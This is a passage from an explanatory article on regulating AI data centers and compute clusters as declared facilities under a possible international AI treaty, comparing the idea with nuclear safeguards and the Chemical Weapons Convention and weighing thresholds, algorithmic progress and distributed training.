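# Data centers and compute clusters as declared facilities under an AI treaty

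## Compute clusters and the case for regulating sites

An international agreement on artificial intelligence could regulate people, software, machines or places. One proposal is to regulate the large computing sites where companies train and run the most advanced AI systems. Each state would report the sites on its territory to a treaty body and open them to agreed checks, which would make them declared facilities. Nuclear safeguards and the Chemical Weapons Convention already rely on similar declarations. No such treaty exists for AI, though the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research organisation, has drafted one.

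### What an AI data center contains

AI data centers run on AI chips, which are processors specialised for the arithmetic of AI models, such as Nvidia's H100 or Google's TPU. Engineers pack the chips tightly into cabinets called racks because the chips have to pass data to one another quickly. A standard Nvidia rack holds 72 chips, stands a little over two metres tall and draws more than 100 kilowatts, enough for 100 American homes, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a guide from the research group Epoch AI. A rack in an ordinary data center commonly draws about 10 kilowatts.

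Almost all of that electricity turns into heat, and air cannot carry it away fast enough. A liquid coolant therefore runs through metal plates mounted on the chips and passes its heat to water, which carries it outdoors to large chillers or evaporative towers. Power comes from the grid through a substation, from nearby gas turbines, or from both, and diesel generators provide backup during outages. Much of this equipment has to be outdoors, where satellites can photograph it.

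A compute cluster is a set of AI chips networked so that they can work on one job. A building full of racks of AI chips is a cluster only if the chips are networked this way, and an outsider cannot see the network. Epoch AI counts a group of buildings as one data center if they stand close together (within about 10 km, as a rule of thumb), share a hardware owner or an operator, and run AI hardware, whether or not a network connects them. One site can hold a single cluster, several clusters, or thousands of servers rented out separately, so a treaty based on sites would cover different things from one based on clusters.

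The jobs are of two kinds, training and inference. In training, the chips process an enormous body of data and repeatedly adjust the model's internal numbers, sharing the adjustments across the cluster. This takes weeks or months and produces a file containing the model. Inference is running the finished model to answer users' requests. Each request occupies a small group of chips for a short time, and an operator can spread the requests over many locations. Distance hardly matters because the signal delay is small compared with the time needed to generate an answer. Epoch AI estimates that a long answer takes about 10 seconds to generate, while a signal takes about 12.5 milliseconds to travel from Texas to New York. The same chips can do both kinds of work, and a duty on the training site alone would not cover use of the model at other sites once somebody copied the file there.

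### Units and scale

A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point, and the total number of FLOP measures how much work a job takes. FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures the speed of the hardware. Since sites use different chips, analysts convert each site's speed into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would match it. Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets one H100-equivalent at 1.979 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the chip's peak speed with 8-bit numbers. Epoch believes most developers of leading models now use this coarse format for training.

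Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 language model from Elon Musk's xAI (now SpaceXAI), took roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP on about 100,000 H100-equivalents. A cluster of that size has a peak speed of about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, at which the training would take 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days. The actual run would have taken longer, because real jobs run well below peak speed.

The other common yardstick is power, measured either as IT power, which is what the computing equipment can draw, or as facility power, which also includes cooling and electrical losses. Epoch AI has published multipliers for converting between the two, based mostly on recent Nvidia hardware. For example, 10,000 chips rated at one kilowatt each total 10 megawatts (MW). The other parts of the servers raise this to 15.3 MW (a factor of 1.53), switches and management machines bring it to 17.4 MW of IT power (1.14), and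 cooling and losses bring it to 24.4 MW of facility power (1.4). A treaty threshold of 20 MW would cover this cluster only if the drafters meant facility power.

The largest operating site is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which SpaceXAI owns. In late November 2026, Epoch AI estimated its IT power at 1,246 MW and its computing capacity at about 1.475 million H100-equivalents. If every chip there could work on one job at peak speed, the site could do the computation used to train Grok 4 in about two days. These are outside estimates, and they change quickly. Earlier the same month, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) listed Colossus 2 at 946 MW, behind a site that Amazon runs for the AI company Anthropic at 1,037 MW. Epoch reports that about 80% of its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, a wider margin than the gap between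 those two sites.

The speed at which sites are built matters as much as their size. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* dates the site's first land clearing to February 2025 and its first 239 MW of working capacity to that October. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that, across the industry, the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and the record for computing capacity every seven months.

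### Five premises

The case for putting duties on sites rests on five premises:

1. Dangerous AI needs a great deal of computing capacity, or compute.
2. That compute sits in few places.
3. Outsiders can find those places.
4. Inspectors can check them at a bearable cost.
5. States can hold somebody to the duty.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, sets out much of the technical argument for regulating sites. It describes compute as necessary, detectable, quantifiable, concentrated and excludable, meaning that others can restrict access to it because it is physical.

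On necessity, the Board points out that the compute behind leading models has doubled about every six months for a decade. This is good evidence of how much compute frontier developers use, but weaker evidence of danger, because a capability that first required a giant cluster may require a much smaller one a few years later. If so, a duty on large sites would cover a given capability only until smaller sites can produce it, and how long that takes depends on how quickly the compute needed for training falls.

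The Board supports its claim of concentration by citing TSMC, which makes roughly 90% of the most advanced AI chips. That figure describes chip manufacturing, so it supports controls on chips better than controls on sites. Epoch AI's census of sites is more relevant. The 99 sites in its database had 15.7 gigawatts of IT power in late November, and Epoch estimated early that month that the database covered 45% of the world's AI computing capacity (with a 90% interval of 30% to 78%). About a hundred sites therefore account for roughly half of the total. Part of the remainder is in sites below 100 MW, which Epoch finds harder to track and which could add up to a significant amount.

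The largest sites are hard to hide. Epoch's analysts recognise them in satellite images by a combination of cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and a substation, and Epoch considers the popular comparison with the Manhattan Project "somewhat inapt" for this reason. Some big operators' sites are harder to recognise. Amazon's standard data center, for example, has no obvious fans outside but can house tens of thousands of AI chips.

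Checking a site is harder than finding it. Cooling equipment indicates roughly how much power the computers can draw, but not what they are computing. The Board thinks that parties could verify the amount of compute, and its division between training and inference, now or in the near future. It is less sure about verification between rivals who do not trust each other and would want the checks built into the hardware. Expert estimates for such a system range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to total impossibility. The dollar figure seems small beside the capital cost of Colossus 2, which Epoch puts at $35.8 billion for the 946 MW version alone. Secrecy may be a bigger obstacle than money, because the Board warns that even a site's location or capacity could reveal other strategically sensitive information.

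Regulating sites also requires deciding who is responsible for each one. A treaty binds states, but *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that private industry has outpaced governments and universities in building AI supercomputers. The state where a site stands would have to pass the duty on to a company, and there may be several candidates. SpaceXAI, for example, owns the chips in Colossus 2 and shares their use with Anthropic and the software company Cursor. An operator can count the chips in its building but may not know what the customers who rent capacity there are doing with them. Epoch often cannot tell who uses a given site, because the rental arrangements are secret. Customers may also be in another country. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued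 efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), a rule that would have little point if a chip's location determined who could use it.

The premises all depend on the threshold, the size at which the agreement starts to cover a cluster. A low threshold makes the agreement more likely to cover whatever turns out to be dangerous, but it also brings in more and smaller sites, which are harder to spot and cost more to inspect in total. With a high threshold, the sites are few and conspicuous, but the case for regulating them then depends on the claim that dangerous AI needs sites of that size. It is quite possible that no single threshold makes all the premises true, even if each is true at some threshold.

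### Other things a treaty could regulate

States could regulate chips, training runs, models or developers instead of sites. They could track AI chips from the factory onward, or require chips that can report on their own use. They could require developers to give notice before any training run above a set number of FLOP, or have outside experts test each model before its release. They could also license developers and deny large-scale compute to any company without a licence.

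Compared with these, a site has the advantage of staying in place. Buildings and chips can be counted, whereas a model is a file that its holder can copy, and the Scientific Advisory Board judges present techniques inadequate for verifying a model's inner workings to other parties. But any harm an AI system does comes from the model and its users, and a duty on the site reaches them only indirectly. It also burdens a lot of harmless work done in the same buildings. Combining these approaches seems more promising than using any one alone. In the Board's sketch, developers notify a government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and compute providers confirm the notice before granting access. The site would then serve mainly as a place to control access, and the developer would have to explain what the compute is for.

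### The diplomatic position in 2026

Governments have so far talked mostly about models and companies. On 22 September 2026, leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission issued a joint call for tighter control of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. According to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026), they want companies to submit models to mandatory testing before release, with access for outside experts, and governments to agree on common standards and share reports of serious incidents. The call also asks UN members to consider founding an international body that would write standards, check compliance, and convene governments when AI systems pass preset capability levels. The signatories include the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore. The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan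 and India did not sign. As reported, the call contains no duty to declare computing sites, though a body that verified compliance would need something it could inspect.

The United States, which has more large AI data centers than any other country, opposes the whole approach. In early September, a White House official said Washington would press G20 members not to create new AI oversight bodies (Stan, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*, 2026). President Trump then rejected international regulation in his speech to the UN General Assembly (Digital Journal, *Trump rejects international regulation of AI*, 2026, published on the day of the 21-country call).

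Washington has been more willing to talk to Beijing alone. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that within days of the speech the two governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November. Its modest agenda, as US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent describes it in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), consists of exchanging practices for testing models before release and setting up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi asked for closer coordination on AI safety risks and Trump repeated his opposition to global rules. The two sides promised more cooperation on AI but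 announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) mentions no mechanism for checking this commitment.

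Two wider efforts were under way by early December. At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to develop a common framework against AI risks within a year. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* describes the closing declaration as a political appeal and found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. A week later the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that he wanted a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety ready for the G20 summit of November 2027. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists four safeguards: human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent assessment of companies, and public benefit. Computing sites are not among them. According to a Politico analysis relayed in Enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για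 το AI*, few people know what form the compact will take, and Burnham will probably avoid any substantial move when he takes over the G20 presidency from Trump in Miami in December.

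## What a declared facility is in nuclear and chemical treaties

Two international bodies already run systems of declared facilities. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects industry under the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC). The IAEA tracks material from place to place, while the OPCW looks at what a plant makes or could make. An AI treaty could borrow from either approach.

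### Nuclear facilities

States that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) without nuclear weapons must conclude a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The template is the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), known by its document number, INFCIRC/153. The state accepts checks on all nuclear material in its peaceful activities, and these checks cover a building because of the material inside it. The template defines a "facility" as one of seven kinds of installation, such as a reactor or an enrichment plant, or any other location that customarily uses more than one "effective kilogram" of nuclear material.

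The effective kilogram is a weighted unit in which material close to weapons grade counts for far more than ordinary reactor fuel. One kilogram of plutonium is one effective kilogram. For uranium enriched to 1% or more, the formula multiplies the weight by the square of the enrichment, which is essentially the share of the isotope uranium-235. One effective kilogram is therefore about 1.2 kg of uranium at 90% enrichment, 25 kg at 20%, or 400 kg at 5%. For natural uranium, it is ten tonnes. The H100-equivalent similarly puts different chips on one scale, but in simple proportion to their speed.

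The main check is material accountancy, a kind of bookkeeping. The IAEA divides facilities into "material balance areas". In each area, the operator records everything that enters and leaves, which gives a book inventory, and periodically measures what is there. The difference between the book inventory and the measured one is the "material unaccounted for". Inspectors take their own measurements. As its formal conclusion for each area, the IAEA states how much material is unaccounted for over a given period and how accurate that figure is.

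INFCIRC/153 also limits how much the IAEA may inspect. A facility with five effective kilograms or less gets at most one routine inspection a year, and the IAEA may allot up to 50 inspector-days a year for a larger reactor. For other plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, the annual limit in inspector-days is 30 times the square root of the plant's effective kilograms, or 450 if that is higher. A plant with 400 effective kilograms could get up to 600 inspector-days a year, and a plant with four times as much material could get only twice as many. During routine inspections, inspectors have access only to the records and to "strategic points" agreed in advance with the state.

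### Correctness, completeness and Iraq

A declaration is incorrect if something in it is false, for instance if a plant holds less plutonium than the state reported. It is incomplete if the state left out something it had to report. Material accountancy is a good test of correctness but a poor test of completeness, because inspectors can only measure material at sites they know about.

Iraq exploited this gap before 1991. It was a party to the NPT, and IAEA inspectors regularly checked the fuel of its research reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they uncovered a large secret weapons programme. Some of the work had taken place in other buildings at Tuwaitha, and Iraq had built an undeclared enrichment plant at Tarmiya. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, writes that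 Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections, and that this drove policymakers to greatly strengthen the system.

Iraq's legal duty covered all nuclear material in the country, but inspectors had too little access. On a routine visit, they could not enter a building next door to a strategic point. INFCIRC/153 allows "special inspections" elsewhere if the IAEA finds a state's information inadequate, but the extra access requires the state's agreement or, in urgent cases, a call for action by the IAEA's Board of Governors. The IAEA also needs some reason to be suspicious.

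The remedy was the Model Additional Protocol, which the IAEA's Board approved in 1997 after four years of work by the secretariat, according to *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, an American legal analysis. The IAEA says the protocol aims to provide credible assurance that a state has no undeclared material or activities, as well as assurance about its declared material. The new powers apply only in states that bring their own protocol into force.

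Japan's protocol took effect in December 1999, and the IAEA's *Protocol Additional to the Agreement Between the Government of Japan* (2000) gives its text. Japan has to describe every building on each nuclear site and supply a map. It also has to declare its uranium mines, government-backed fuel-cycle research that involves no nuclear material, workshops that make centrifuge parts and other specialised equipment, exports of such equipment, and its plans for the next ten years. Much of this covers the industry that supports nuclear work rather than the nuclear material itself. A state building a secret enrichment plant would need centrifuges, so inspectors who know the workshops have a better chance of noticing the attempt.

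Inspectors also gained wider access. They may ask to see any place on a declared site at 24 hours' notice, or at two hours' notice if they combine the request with another inspection there. Elsewhere in Japan, they may name any location and take samples of air, soil or dust. If Japan cannot let them in, it must make every reasonable effort to meet their needs at a nearby location or by other means. The visits are selective because the IAEA may not check the declarations "mechanistically or systematically". Their stated purposes include settling questions about "correctness and completeness". In return, Japan can insist on "managed access" to protect commercial secrets, provided the inspectors can still reach a credible conclusion.

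Baker reviews this system, the arms limitation treaties between Washington and Moscow, and the bans on nuclear tests. He finds that in each group, the strongest widely used system has had no known major failure and detected the few known attempts at serious violation. For non-proliferation, that system is safeguards with an Additional Protocol. The older safeguards concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly missed undeclared ones, although every weapons programme involved was discovered or abandoned before it produced a weapon.

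This record is encouraging, but it includes only known attempts, and there are too few of them to estimate the odds of catching the next one with much confidence. The contrast between the older and newer safeguards is more useful to treaty drafters because it suggests that checking only what states declare is not enough. Even under the newer, stronger safeguards, the IAEA looks for undeclared sites partly with tips that national intelligence agencies choose to share, according to Baker.

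### Chemical plants

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, states organise their declarations by plant site. The Convention's Verification Annex, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), defines a plant site as one or more plants in one place "under one operational control", together with the offices, laboratories, warehouses and waste treatment they share. A plant is a largely self-contained building or area within the site. It contains one or more units, which are sets of equipment that handle a chemical.

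According to UK government guidance for industry (2016), the Convention sorts chemicals into three schedules, based roughly on their commercial use and their relevance to chemical warfare. Schedule 1 contains weapons agents such as sarin, which have little or no peaceful use. Schedule 2 chemicals have larger civilian markets, and Schedule 3 chemicals have the largest. The quantity that triggers mandatory declaration is usually lower than the quantity that triggers routine inspection.

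| Chemicals | Declaration required above | Routine inspection possible above |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | separate, stricter rules | all declared facilities |
| Schedule 2A, marked with an asterisk | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Other Schedule 2A | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2B | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Unlisted organic chemicals | 200 tonnes per site | 200 tonnes |
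| Unlisted organic chemicals with phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | 30 tonnes per plant | 200 tonnes |

All quantities are annual. The Schedule 2 declaration levels are a tenth of the inspection levels, according to the UK government's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025). *Thresholds*, a page from India's national authority for the Convention (NACWC), lists the inspection levels for Schedules 2 and 3 and for unlisted chemicals. A US notice in the Federal Register (1999) gives the rule for Schedule 1. A Schedule 2 plant must still be declared during a brief pause in production, because the Verification Annex (FAS's copy) requires a declaration if the plant exceeded the threshold in any of the previous three years or is expected to exceed it in the next year.

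The last two rows of the table cover plants that need not handle any listed chemical. According to the UK guidance, their "versatile production capabilities" make them relevant. A factory that makes ordinary organic chemicals could switch to more dangerous ones. The rules for these plants are lighter. The initial declaration, in the version that NACWC reproduces, is mainly a list of sites, and routine inspections could not begin until April 2000, three years after the Convention entered into force.

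The CWC deals with undeclared activity through challenge inspections, which let any member demand an inspection of any place on another member's territory, declared or not. The accused state cannot refuse, though it may shield secrets unrelated to the accusation. In the Convention's first 25 years, no member requested one. The threat of inspection may have deterred some violations, which would be hard to observe. But a request is an open accusation, and the accuser would be embarrassed if the inspectors found nothing and might face a similar request in return. An AI treaty that relied on challenge inspections to find hidden clusters would be using an untested tool.

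### Proposals for an "IAEA for AI"

In 2023 academics, companies and public figures, including UN Secretary-General António Guterres, called for an AI agency modelled on the IAEA. Most gave few details, but Belfield (2024) supplies many in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. His International AI Agency would set safety standards, monitor compliance and help spread the benefits of AI, just as the IAEA both promotes and polices nuclear energy. It would start with shared testing of models and reach trial inspections of data centers in the last of five phases. Belfield takes encouragement from the IAEA's history, because its first safeguards applied only to research reactors and small power reactors.

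Belfield answers three criticisms. The first is that states agree far less about the danger of AI than they did about nuclear weapons in 1957. Belfield replies that major governments already see frontier AI as a security concern, and that testing will supply the missing evidence. This reply looks optimistic in 2026, given Washington's opposition to any new oversight body. The second criticism is that AI is intangible software. Belfield concedes this for the finished model but points out that training requires expensive equipment and a great deal of electricity. That reply covers training but not the later use of a copied model. The third criticism is that the IAEA itself has failed, and Belfield replies that it has been remarkably successful by most assessments. Baker's distinction between older and newer safeguards is more informative, because the older ones failed and the newer ones, as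 far as anyone knows, have not.

Belfield also describes a rival proposal for an International AI Organisation that, like the international civil aviation body, would certify whole jurisdictions. It would judge how well each state regulates its own companies, so it would have less need for a list of declared facilities.

In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) examines whether each of 24 IAEA verification tools has an AI counterpart, without taking a side on whether an AI version of the agency should exist. The closest counterpart to nuclear bookkeeping would be a confidential inventory of all the hardware in a data center. She considers this sound in concept but not very feasible at present, because no international body has the power to require it. On this view, declared facilities depend on a political decision that states have yet to make. She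 rates a public database of news, patents and shipping records highly because researchers could build it without anyone's permission.

### Which precedent fits which feature

Nuclear bookkeeping suits AI chips rather well. Chips are separate items, so inspectors could count them and check serial numbers without the measurement errors that complicate work with powders and liquids. Baker notes that uranium and plutonium are unusually easy to track because they are rare and emit radiation. Chips have no such natural marker, but they come from very few suppliers. According to Belfield, each nuclear-related item under international export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies. INFCIRC/153 leaves out mining and ore processing, and its full procedures start once nuclear material is pure enough for fuel or enrichment.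 A chip register would need a similar starting point, perhaps when chips leave the factory.

Past use leaves less physical evidence in a data center than in an enrichment plant. Enrichment changes the uranium itself, and plants shed particles that inspectors can collect on a cloth. Training a forbidden model leaves the chip physically unchanged, and the product is a file, not a material that inspectors can measure. The operator's logs may record the job, but the operator can delete or falsify them. Counting chips could therefore verify a limit on cluster size, but it could verify a limit on the FLOP used in a training run only by showing that the site was too small to exceed it.

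The CWC is the more useful model for changes of use. AI chips can switch between training and inference, much as a versatile chemical factory can switch products. The CWC covers plants based on what they could make. It imposes light duties on them and adds inspections for the larger producers. An AI treaty could similarly require states to list clusters above a modest size and allow inspections only of those perhaps ten times larger. The nuclear rules help with idle sites. Under Japan's protocol, a "closed-down" facility has stopped work and no longer holds nuclear material, but it counts as "decommissioned" only when its essential equipment has been removed or made inoperable. By the same logic, a data center with empty racks could stay on the list if it still had its power and cooling equipment.

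Chips can also be moved, so a treaty that listed only buildings would lose track of them once they left. The nuclear rules fit this problem better than the chemical ones because they treat movement as normal. A state must normally tell the IAEA at least two weeks before it prepares more than one effective kilogram of nuclear material for export, and smaller shipments to the same country within three months count together. The IAEA may seal the shipment, and it can check imports as they are unpacked. Within a country, the state reports changes in each area's inventory.

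Clusters, too, could be split to stay below a threshold. The older nuclear rules, reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), exempt reactors below 3 megawatts of thermal power, but only up to a total of 6 megawatts per state. An AI treaty could limit the total capacity of a state's exempt clusters in the same way. The chemical thresholds are less consistent, because the 200-tonne rule adds up production across a whole site, while the 30-tonne rule applies to each plant.

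Neither treaty covers hardware that improves as fast as AI chips do. The definition of an effective kilogram has not needed to change since 1972, because the physics of a bomb is stable. The CWC's lists can change, but slowly. The OPCW's edition of the Convention records changes to Schedule 1 that took effect in June 2020, 23 years after the treaty did. Japan's protocol is a better precedent because the IAEA's Board can amend the protocol's lists of activities and equipment on expert advice, and the changes apply four months later. It is unclear whether major powers would let an AI body change a threshold that quickly.

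Secrecy and cost look more manageable. Baker argues that states should be able to tolerate disclosing the location of data centers, since nearly all states disclosed their nuclear energy sites and the superpowers exchanged the locations of nuclear weapon bases. INFCIRC/153 also lets a state keep its most sensitive design documents on its premises for inspectors to read there. Baker's rough calculations suggest that inspecting data centers would cost no more than states accepted for nuclear sites, provided that consumer chips offer no loophole. If each of the 99 sites in Epoch AI's database received 50 inspector-days a year, the ceiling for a reactor, the total would be about 4,950 inspector-days, or the work of 17 full-time inspectors by the IAEA's measure. However, Baker's conclusions assume that secure ways to inspect chips without exposing their users' data will be developed first, and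 checking a hundred thousand chips could take far longer than checking a reactor's fuel.

The choice of precedent also affects which states must accept inspections. INFCIRC/153 was written for states without nuclear weapons. The five recognised nuclear powers, including the United States and China, accept IAEA inspections only at sites they volunteer. An AI treaty on that model would exempt the states that matter most. The CWC is closer to what an AI treaty would need, because it applies the same duties to all its members, and the United States and China have both joined. The treaties between Washington and Moscow are also relevant, because under the later ones each side's inspectors visited the other's missile sites.

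Shared computing has no good precedent in the nuclear or chemical treaties. The company that runs a reactor or a chemical plant generally knows what it is making, but the operator of a shared data center may not know what its customers are running. The chemical treaty's test of "one operational control" would still put the duty to declare on the operator.

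## Whether advanced AI will keep needing large sites

Developers train leading models in large clusters mainly because the chips have to exchange results constantly. Typically, each group of chips holds a copy of the model, works through its own share of the data and calculates how the model's numbers should change. All the groups then average their changes before starting the next step, and a training run has many thousands of steps. For a model with 400 billion numbers stored at two bytes each, a full set of changes is 800 gigabytes. A link of 400 gigabits per second, which is standard in modern data centers, could carry that in 16 seconds, while a 100-megabit home connection would need almost 18 hours.

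Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, gives two further reasons for using a single site. Technicians can maintain all the hardware in one place, and chips that share memory cope better with breakdowns. Breakdowns are common in large training runs. Meta had 419 hardware failures in 54 days, about one every three hours, while training Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 chips.

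These reasons all concern efficiency. Slow links make training more expensive but not impossible, so the first two premises depend on how much a developer would lose by spreading training across sites and how many chips it needs.

### The growth of the largest sites

So far, companies have kept building larger sites. According to Epoch AI's analysis of June 2026, the record for a single site rose from 100,000 H100-equivalents at Colossus 1 in September 2024 to about 760,000 at Meta's Prometheus site in May 2026. The fitted growth rate is 3.3 times a year, but it is based on only ten data points. When Epoch varied them at random to reflect likely errors, nine in ten results fell between 2.3 and 5.1 times a year. Colossus 2, at 1.475 million in late November, is almost exactly on the trend. Epoch expected no site to be much larger until the second half of 2027. Two sites of about 3.5 million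 and 3.7 million H100-equivalents should then bring the record back to the trend around the end of 2027.

Power has grown more slowly, by a factor of about 2.3 a year, because newer chips do more with each watt. If both trend estimates are right, a cluster of fixed capacity needs roughly 30% less power each year, even without better algorithms.

The trend is weaker evidence for the first premise than it looks. Companies also build large sites to serve their users, and one site may hold several clusters. Companies find such sites worth building, but this doesn't show how small a cluster could produce the same model. Limited power supply may also push developers away from relying on one large site. Epoch AI's *AI Supercomputers* notes that Colossus relied on mobile generators because the local grid could not supply enough power, and suggests that developers may train future models across several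 sites to get around such limits.

### Better algorithms and the life of a threshold

Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute. Estimates of how fast this happens vary widely:

| Source | Central estimate, per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | none given | 2 to 6 times |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 times | 1 to 50 times |
| Tadepalli | 2.5 times | 1.5 to 7.5 times |

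The range in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) comes from a 2024 study. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, later combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale. They fitted the equation C = k log F + b, where C is capability, F is training compute in FLOP, and b is the quality of the algorithms. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). With their central values of 0.297 for Δb and 0.168 for k, this factor is about 6. Their estimate of k is weak because they could base it only on three generations of Meta's LLaMA models. Two of these gave yearly factors of 4 and 5, and the third gave 20.

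*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pools four estimates of how quickly AI is becoming more compute-efficient. The main one concerns the compute needed to run a model at a fixed score on graduate-level science questions, and the other three concern training. A treaty drafter could reasonably plan for efficiency to improve by a factor of 3 each year and allow for the risk of a factor of 6.

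Suppose a dangerous capability first appears on a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents, about the size of the one that trained Grok 4, and the treaty covers clusters above a lower threshold. If the compute needed to reach that capability falls by a factor of r each year and the length of the run stays the same, developing it will require a cluster covered by the treaty for ln(100,000 / threshold) / ln(r) years.

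| Threshold, in H100-equivalents | Time covered at 3 times a year | Time covered at 6 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 8 months | 5 months |
| 10,000 | 2.1 years | 1.3 years |
| 1,000 | 4.2 years | 2.6 years |
| 16 | 8.0 years | 4.9 years |

The last row is the threshold in MIRI's proposal. Within a decade, developers would be able to reach the capability at sites below even that limit. With a limit of 10,000, they might be able to do so before most states had ratified the treaty.

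Developers could also make do with a smaller cluster by training for longer, but a rival who starts later with better hardware and methods can overtake a slow run. Using a formula from Epoch AI, Rahman calculates that the longest worthwhile run is about four and a half months at today's rates of progress. A strict treaty would slow that progress. Rahman assumes that algorithms would improve by only 50% a year under MIRI's proposal, in which case a threshold of 10,000 would last 5.7 years instead of 2.1. But the longest worthwhile run would also stretch to about two years, and in that time a cluster less than a fifth as large could do the same work.

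The objection has a good answer for at least some dangers. Developers have been raising the compute behind the largest training runs by about 5 times a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so new capabilities will probably keep appearing first at large sites. Treaty obligations on those sites would give governments some warning before the same capabilities spread to smaller ones. Large sites will remain relevant to dangers from the most capable models of the time for as long as developers gain from scale. But if the danger is a fixed ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, the size threshold for covered sites has to keep falling as smaller sites become able to produce it.

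That will be hard to arrange, since growth in ordinary use creates pressure to raise thresholds. The EU's AI Act presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP have "high impact capabilities". *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites a recommendation to raise this to 10²⁶. Colossus 2 could do 10²⁵ FLOP in just under an hour if all its chips ran at peak speed on one job.

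The decay may be slower for small clusters. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) puts the gain over ten years at perhaps only 20-fold for training runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, or about 1.35 times a year, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold, or 2.7 times a year. A single H100 could finish a run of that size in five seconds, so this is weak evidence about clusters of a thousand chips. The paper also attributes 72% of the measured gains (on a logarithmic scale, at 2023 levels of compute) to one change, the move to the transformer design that current language models use. Progress may therefore come in jumps, and a treaty that lowered its threshold by a fixed percentage each year could suddenly fall behind.

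Tracking individual chips would not slow any of this, but it would give the treaty body a record of the smaller clusters before they mattered. Lowering the threshold would then not require searching for thousands of new sites from scratch.

### Training across several sites

Developers can also have their chips exchange results less often. Each site trains its own copy of the model for a while, and then the sites compress their changes, share them and average them. The copies diverge between exchanges, which wastes some of the work, but training can then work with far slower links between sites.

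As of May 2026, the largest published run with the best-known family of these methods was Covenant-72B, according to Rahman. The model took 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP to train and matched the quality of Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023. Training Grok 4 took about a thousand times as much compute, and a cluster the size of the one used for it could have done Covenant's arithmetic in 40 minutes at peak speed. Companies have also linked whole data center campuses into one cluster. Epoch AI describes this as uncommon and says it has so far been demonstrated only below the scale of leading models. However, a company that linked its own campuses would have no obligation to tell anyone.

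A rule based on sites would still mostly work if developers linked a few big campuses. Rahman cites a 2025 study by Sevilla and Troynikov, who concluded that developers could join 23 large data centers with 4,800 km of fibre into a single system drawing 10 gigawatts. The average site would draw about 435 megawatts, enough to count as a covered cluster under any plausible definition. The treaty would need to add linked sites together only when it limited the size of a training run.

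Training across many small sites is a more serious problem. Rahman finds that a determined developer could train models above existing and proposed compute thresholds on scattered hardware that no proposed registration rule would cover, though at a higher cost than in one cluster. Rahman works at MIRI, and the finding counts against MIRI's own draft treaty, which is some reason to take it seriously. It is still an extrapolation, since Covenant-72B fell short even of the 10²⁴ FLOP at which MIRI's proposal would ban training. A strict treaty would give developers a reason to accept the extra cost, which they mostly lack today.

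Chip tracking helps most when training is scattered. Scattered training is less efficient, so it takes more chips in total, and a developer would find it harder to keep them all out of a register that covered most of the world's supply. Rahman thinks that a register, combined with rewards for whistleblowers, challenge inspections and ordinary intelligence work, would make such training detectable again. Rahman would also add a limit on memory to MIRI's definition of a covered cluster. On this view, site declarations remain useful but are no longer enough on their own.

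### Capability from running models

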